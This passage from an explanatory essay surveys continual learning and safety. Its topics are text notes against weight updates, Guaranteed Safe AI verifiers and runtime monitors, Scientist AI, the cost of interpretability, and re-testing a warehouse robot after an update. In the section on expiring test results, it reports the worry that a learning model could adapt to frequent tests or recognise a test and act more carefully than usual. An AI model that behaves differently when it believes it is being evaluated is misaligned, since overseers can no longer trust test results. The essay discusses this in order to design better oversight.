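Notes can also contradict each other. If one instruction has the robot wait for red and another has it wait for green, Claude may pick either, according to Anthropic. Claude also follows instructions less reliably when a file grows beyond about 200 lines. Shortening the file helps, but each rewrite may drop an important exception, such as "only the loading-bay door". If a memory index is too long, Claude Code loads only the beginning. The rest stays on disk, so a person who reads the whole file sees more than Claude does at the start of a session.

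*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of text memory, points out the opposite problem, in which notes influence a model too much. It reports that Kimi K2.5, a language model from China, kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations, while Claude ignored the note.

An agent may still make a mistake after reading a correct note about how to avoid it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes a bug that happened five times while he was building software with Claude. Claude saved a lesson after each failure, but he writes, "The behavior doesn't change." This is one programmer's experience, and it doesn't show how many other mistakes the notes prevented. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without the notes.

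*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests what happens, under controlled conditions, when a system keeps rewriting its instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on three unrelated tasks in sequence, with 500 examples each: using tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. With GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, performance on the finance questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage. After the biology stage, it had fallen almost to its starting level.

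The same test included ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice and edits it by adding, keeping or dropping individual entries. This should protect old advice better than rewriting the whole playbook. ACE was slightly more stable than GEPA, but its finance performance also rose and then fell when the biology stage began, so catastrophic forgetting can still occur when an agent stores what it learns as readable text.

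But this loss does not necessarily happen with every text memory. Both methods carried one body of text from task to task, and neither revisited old examples. An agent that kept its finance advice in a separate file and opened it only for finance questions might have avoided much of the loss. Text helped more when the type of task stayed the same and the agent's own actions changed its surroundings. In that setting, ACE did better than the unassisted model at every sequence length tested, though success still fell as the sequences got longer.

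### The case that learning needs new weights

Researchers disagree about how much a frozen model can gain from better notes. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that notes cannot support open-ended learning, by which he means building up whole new fields of knowledge. He compares a frozen model to a person from 30,000 BC who receives a database of modern textbooks and has to design a laser scanner. Every useful sentence contains unfamiliar words, such as "laser" and "beam diameter", and their explanations contain more. The person could use the database only after years of study, which would change their brain.

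His argument about language models has two main premises. The first is that understanding a new field means building concepts on top of one another. For example, nobody can grasp eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. The second is that a model has to make sense of its context within the fixed number of layers it uses to produce each token, and then starts on the next token with the same weights. He concludes that writing more notes doesn't help, because they are like extra pages in a textbook the model doesn't understand.

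One reader replied that writing does add depth. Each new token goes back into the first layer, so a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can pass information through up to 32,000 layers in sequence. The model could write an explanation of matrices suited to how it processes text, then use that explanation in its early layers to understand eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write such explanations.

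This route passes on little information at each step, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers. The key-value cache keeps earlier activations available, but only to layers above the ones that produced them. Byrnes also replies that the textbook already contains good explanations, and doubts that any text could get an untrained model to understand eigenvectors in one pass. Given the reader's point, he hasn't proved this impossible, though learning a whole field this way might be very inefficient.

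### The case for text and retrieval

According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, most of what an agent learns in a job is specific to one employer, such as where the documents are or which language a client prefers. The essay argues that even a month's records are too little data to train such facts into the weights reliably. The agent can instead keep short reminders in its context and longer documentation on disk. Every few months the developer releases a more capable model, which inherits the notes and can shorten them.

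The essay uses made-up numbers to show that there is enough room. Suppose a model has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, it fills the other half in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. But the model may still use the notes poorly. The essay attributes today's weak results to models being bad at judging what a fresh copy of themselves will need to know. It suggests training them for this: one copy writes notes after a task, another attempts further tasks with those notes, and the reward depends on how well both do. Some of the further tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note.

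The author has not tested this scheme and acknowledges that a penalty on length could make the notes very dense and hard to read. This would be a serious drawback for anyone who prefers text memory because people can inspect it. The reward could favour notes that another copy of the model can use but a person can't understand.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides partly agree. Byrnes accepts that language models can combine concepts they already have in new ways, and the loading-bay door example requires no new concept. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that general gains in intelligence will come from the next model, not from notes. They disagree mainly about how much valuable work requires concepts that the weights lack. Large private codebases are a difficult case, because they may contain many interlocking ideas that appear nowhere in the training data. Byrnes cites the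 trouble models have with them as evidence for his view, but that trouble might shrink as models get better at using long contexts and notes.

Byrnes proposes an experiment that he says nobody has run. Developers would train a model on text that contains no linear algebra or anything derived from it, then freeze its weights and give it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. A fair version would let the model write unlimited notes and compare it with a copy that was also trained on the books. If the frozen model matched the trained copy and went on to make discoveries of its own, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's second premise. If it failed while the trained copy succeeded, better notes would seem a poor substitute for weight changes, at least at that model size.

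Evidence about professional work would require a longer comparison. Two copies of a model could do the same job for several months, one only keeping notes and the other also updating its weights. If notes are enough, the first copy should keep improving even as its lessons start to depend on one another. If Byrnes's concern applies to ordinary jobs, the first copy's progress should level off while the other's continues.

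Results so far are mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of its settings. Only self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, ended the three-task sequence with every score at or above its starting level. But it struggled to replace outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning did that best, although noisy rewards could disrupt it. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, by contrast, two memory systems outside the weights did about as well as training when each simulated user had a separate model. Both studies used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer for these comparisons, and models that small may be much worse than the largest ones at writing and using notes.

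## Proposals for keeping a changing world model open to inspection

A system that keeps learning can store what it learns in text notes, which are easy to read but untested, or in a neural network that keeps training, which is easy to test but hard to read. Two research programmes try to avoid this choice by making the world model a separate part that engineers can check directly and recheck when it changes.

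### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds as long as the world model is right.

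In the warehouse, the world model could include the claim that the loading-bay door opens on green in 98% of attempts. The specification could require that the robot hit a shut door on fewer than one trip in a million. The verifier would then have to prove that the robot's choices stay within this limit, given the world model's claims about doors, brakes and sensors. The network that makes the choices can remain unreadable, because the proof covers its outputs. People still need to read the world model, because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's assumptions.

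Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned black-box simulator, such as the one inside DreamerV3, would be at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A separate scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered. Testing a program against recorded history, as Memento 3 does, would rank much lower.

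In this design, the world model can be a set of competing theories whose probabilities change as data arrive. While the system runs, a monitor can check for signs that the model is inaccurate and, if it finds them, switch off the main controller. A backup controller then brings the system to a safe state, because switching off something like a moving vehicle can be dangerous. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period, after which it stops unless it passes verification again.

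Time limits are useful because the risk of error builds up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a guarantee covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. Renewing the approval every 100 steps helps only if engineers use the renewals to find and correct errors in the model. Otherwise, ten periods at 99% each still give 90% over 1,000 steps.

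A proof also applies to only one version of the world model. If the system revises its rule about the loading-bay door, the verifier has to check the robot's behaviour again under the new rule. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verifying each new AI system to take far fewer resources once good specifications and methods exist, but a world model that changes every day would need new proofs much more often than once per system.

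Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model accurately. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. For people, who are especially hard to predict, it can list a range of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. A worker in the aisle might stop, turn or run, and the verifier would have to show that the robot is safe in every case. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't show that anyone could read such a model, and they accept that there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model has to cover human behaviour.

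### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. It has much in common with the design in the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, which Yoshua Bengio also worked on. Scientist AI's world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, uses those theories to answer questions of the form "How probable is Y, given X?" The inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

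The theories are statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language, so people could read them. The system considers many theories at once and gives each theory T a probability based on the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

Here P(D | T) is the probability of the data given the theory, and L is the theory's length in bits, which penalises complicated theories as in the idealised version of Memento 3.

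Suppose the system has two theories about the loading-bay door. In the first, the door opens on green but jams 2% of the time. In the second, this was true until a recent change, and the door now opens only on red. Both fit the old records equally well, but the second takes 10 more bits to write down, so it starts out 1,024 times less likely. The table shows what happens as the robot fails to get through on green.

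| Recent failures on green | Probability that the rule has changed | Predicted chance that green works next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 | 5% | 93% |
| 2 | 71% | 28% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |

Scientist AI would revise its prediction much sooner than the Online Agent, because one of its theories allows the rule to change.

A third theory, that the door is broken, would explain the failures on green just as well. The system would then divide probability between "broken" and "opens on red" until someone tried the door on red. The system couldn't try the door itself, but Bengio and colleagues intend its predictions to help people design such experiments.

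Reading the theories doesn't fully show how the system will answer questions. The inference machine learns from examples that the world model generates, so after the theories change it may need further training before its answers reflect them. DreamerV3's actor has the same problem when someone corrects its world model. The manager should therefore read the leading theory about the door and also check the inference machine's predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's answers will be approximate, but argue that more computing power will bring them closer to the correct probabilities. Those probabilities are correct only relative to the available theories, so a better inference machine won't help if the world model never includes a theory in which a door's rule can change.

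### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues plan to start by training an existing language model to propose explanations and estimate the risks of an action, with the longer-term goal of training the full system from scratch. They note that researchers have so far used the underlying methods only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those in leading AI models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes some of the necessary models as still "challenging to construct".

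Researchers have built some of the parts separately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that language models could write world models as programs, and by 2026 Memento 3 and Schema were doing this for puzzle games. Memento 3 can keep several theories at once, though it doesn't calculate their probabilities. But neither system has a formal safety specification, and passing a replay check doesn't prove that a model will fit future observations. Both are far from the household robot that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch as an example, which would keep learning with a guarantee that it never harms anyone.

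### Byrnes's objection

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability to make advanced AI safe. He has in mind future systems that learn somewhat as the brain does, with a "giant unlabeled world-model", and he raises four problems:

- Some of what the system knows may be very hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses.
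- Even if people could understand any single entry by studying it carefully, there might be millions of entries.
- The world model would keep changing, so people would have to keep pausing the system to analyse it again.
- A company that kept pausing its system might lose out to a less careful competitor.

A rough calculation shows how serious the second and third problems are. If a world model had 5 million entries and each took ten minutes to check, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years to check them all. If 1% of the entries changed every day, checking the changes would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

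Engineers could reduce the work by reading only the parts that matter most. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a model in which 50 features make it refuse harmful requests. Automated tools could check those 50 after every update, which might also reveal a problem before it affects the model's behaviour. But the initiative acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, and a short list can miss a danger that nobody expected. If a robot learned a new way to bypass its braking system, the features for braking might look the same as before.

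Designs such as Scientist AI offer a different answer, because their theories would be labelled. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a world model can be much simpler than the skill of acting well in that world. They point out that the rules of Go fit on a page, while a network that plays it well is comparatively large. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument using chess. The argument is encouraging for a warehouse, where a list of doors and their rules could be fairly short. It is less convincing for a system that has to deal with people, because much of what a good salesperson knows might never fit into clear statements.

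The need to pause seems easier to deal with, because engineers can inspect a saved copy of the new version while the old one keeps working. But delaying the update is risky when it corrects a dangerous mistake, and competition still pushes companies to keep the checks short.

These replies make it plausible that people can inspect important parts of a changing world model. They don't show that inspection is enough to make the system safe, which is the claim Byrnes disputes. He supports interpretability as one part of a broader plan.

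### Why earlier test results expire

If nobody can read the whole model, people have to rely partly on tests. Developers normally test a model before release and publish the results in a model card, which describes its abilities and limitations. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (a 2025 talk, updated in February 2026), Chan points out that these results describe the model as it was at release and may no longer apply once it starts to learn. Current tests are also too expensive to repeat constantly. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day.

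The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how an imaginary coding assistant could drift without anyone attacking it. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons for asking. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually become less willing to refuse anyone. Similarly, a warehouse robot that learned for months from workers who always stepped out of its way might start braking later than it did in its safety test.

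Repeating the test may not reveal this. Chan warns that a model could adapt to tests it encounters often, especially if the results feed back into its training. It might also learn to recognise a test and be more careful than usual.

Ordinary finetuning provides some evidence of such side effects. Chan cites a finding that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a language model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that started talking about goblins more often after training rewarded it for a "nerdy" personality. Developers trained these models deliberately, so the examples suggest what could go wrong in a system that keeps learning but don't show how often it would.

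Old test results can become unreliable even if the weights stay fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) points out that testers can put a fresh language model through thousands of scenarios but can't easily give it a realistic memory of several months' work, because later notes depend on earlier ones and on what happened in between. According to the post, updates are less worrying when they are readable and limited in size, because people can check a text file for troubling changes, or remove it if the agent has moved too far from the version they tested.

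Regulation that treats a model as a finished product has the same problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests monitoring models after release, since accidental forgetting or deliberately supplied harmful data might make them unsafe. The Oxford initiative proposes requiring new tests whenever a model moves too far from the version that passed the old ones. It is unclear how to measure this distance, because the size of the change in a network's weights only partly predicts how much it forgets. A model could therefore stay within a limit on weight changes and still lose an important ability.

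*CENTRY* (2026) instead treats risk as hidden and uses each new interaction to update its estimates of the risks from a system's data, hardware and models. It assumes that these risks change slowly, which suits gradual wear better than a sudden change, such as someone rewiring a door overnight.

Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model treats equivalent situations alike. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A tester could similarly check that the warehouse robot treats each door the same in the morning and the evening, whichever colour opens it. The tester wouldn't have to update the correct answers after the rewiring. But a robot that was consistently wrong about a door would still pass. Chan also notes that researchers have not yet applied these tests to continual learning.

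In the longer term, Chan would like models to protect some beliefs more strongly than others. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of knowledge as a web, with firmly held beliefs at the centre and more easily changed ones at the edge. For the robot, "never drive into a person" belongs at the centre and the colour of a door's light at the edge. A method such as elastic weight consolidation might hold the central beliefs in place, so engineers would have less to recheck after each update. They would first have to find those beliefs in the network and make sure they were right, and Chan leaves open how to do either.

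### Testing how behaviour develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing a system after every update would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and learn separately from each user. They instead propose studying trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it gains experience.

They describe a system's output y as a random choice with probabilities

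p(y | z, x)

where x is the current input and z is everything the system carries over from the past, including its memories and weights. In a frozen model without memory, z never changes, so the same input always leads to the same probabilities. In a system that learns, z changes with each experience. Because z is too large to compare directly, Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise the system in a behavioural profile, which covers what it can do and what it tends to do. Their method has four steps:

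1. Before release, evaluators put copies of the system through long series of sessions in a controlled environment, or sandbox. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the system, or from the system's own choices.
2. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and measure each copy's profile.
3. They use the results to estimate which profiles the system can reach and how likely each one is.
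4. They train a monitor on the same records. After release, it uses a copy's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast the copy's profile, so that people can intervene early.

The monitor works only if small differences between copies have small effects. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two robots starts at 0.001 and doubles every session, it reaches about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point twice as accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only one session.

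A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. The rewired door could create two, since a robot that discovers the new rule keeps using the door, while one that concludes the door is broken keeps avoiding it. If every robot in the sandbox discovered the rule, the evaluators wouldn't learn that the second pattern was possible. More runs help, but if one history in 1,000 leads to the bad outcome, 500 independent runs still have a 61% chance of missing it. An attacker could also choose inputs that lead to that outcome.

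Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that avoid these problems. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes different copies more alike when they receive the same data. For example, a running average that gives each new attempt a weight of 10% reduces the difference between two robots' estimates by 10% each time. After 22 shared attempts, about a tenth of the original difference is left. Developers could also limit how much a system learns before its next check, or use a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

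All this is still mostly a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not test a sandbox or monitor of their own, though they cite a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. They also leave open how common chaos and hidden attractors are in real learning systems. Even a good forecast of behaviour wouldn't tell the manager which rule the robot had learned, so they recommend combining forecasts with other safeguards, such as memory that people can read.

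### One update of the warehouse robot

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow system with well-defined tasks can go through full tests after each update. The warehouse robot may be narrow enough for this. The following procedure uses made-up numbers for illustration and combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately.

The robot has failed three times at the loading-bay door on green and got through twice on red. Overnight, its dynamics model trains on these five attempts, which produces a new version. An engineer then has to decide whether to use it:

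1. Record the change. The engineer has saved the old weights, the robot's notes and the settings of its probes together as one version. A log lists the five attempts and describes the intended change: the loading-bay door now opens on red instead of green.
2. Compare the old and new models. The engineer asks both to predict the outcome of 400 situations, covering 40 doors, two colours of light and five kinds of load. Only the ten predictions for the loading bay should change. In fact 14 do, because the new model also predicts the wrong outcome in four situations at the cold store.
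3. Rerun the tests. The engineer first corrects the questions about the loading bay, since the old answers are now wrong. The new model passes these and the tests for most other doors, but fails at the cold store. The robot never trains on any of the test questions.
4. Refit the probes. The old probe for a green light still ranks images almost perfectly, but it now labels too many red lights as green. The engineer resets its threshold using newly labelled images. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction still changes the predictions, so the model still uses this information.
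5. Accept the update or roll it back. The engineer rejects the new model because of the cold store and restores the old version, including its notes.

The rollback restores the false rule about green, so the robot must avoid the loading bay for now. The engineer retrains the old model on the five attempts, this time mixed with recordings from the other 39 doors, but leaves out recordings made at the loading bay before the rewiring because they would teach the old rule. The second version changes exactly ten predictions and passes all the tests. The engineer approves it for a week, during which a monitor compares its predictions with what happens.

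Some earlier research supports parts of this procedure. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) proposes a way to monitor, retrain and certify learning systems for military use, but its experiments cover only the monitoring and retraining. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) recommends testing systems while they learn, especially when safety is at stake, even though this takes more time. It also notes that the storage needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

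| Step | Evidence that it can work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the change | Memento 3 keeps every version of its rulebook and program | Storage |
| Compare the models | Crosscoders have revealed features that changed between saved versions of language models | Further training of the crosscoder after each update |
| Rerun the tests | Cursor tests each new version of Composer, but Chan notes that metamorphic tests are untried in continual learning | Computing time and people to correct the answers |
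| Refit the probes | Duan's retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the accuracy that the old ones had lost | New labelled examples, or a map between versions |
| Accept or roll back | Restoring a saved copy is simple, but rules for when to do so, such as Pacchiardi and colleagues' circuit-breakers, are still proposals | Delay and the return of old mistakes |

Saving every version of a small model takes little storage. A model with 35 million weights at four bytes each takes up 140 megabytes, so a year of daily versions needs about 51 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs 2 terabytes per version.

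Tests for rare failures can require many more trials. If the robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials. Repeating that many trials at real doors after every update may be impractical, and a simulator helps only if its doors follow the current rules.

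Small changes can also add up without any single update looking suspicious. If the engineer looks closely only at updates that change more than four of the 400 predictions, 50 smaller updates could together change half of them. The engineer therefore needs to compare each new version with the last one that people checked in full, as well as with the one just before it.
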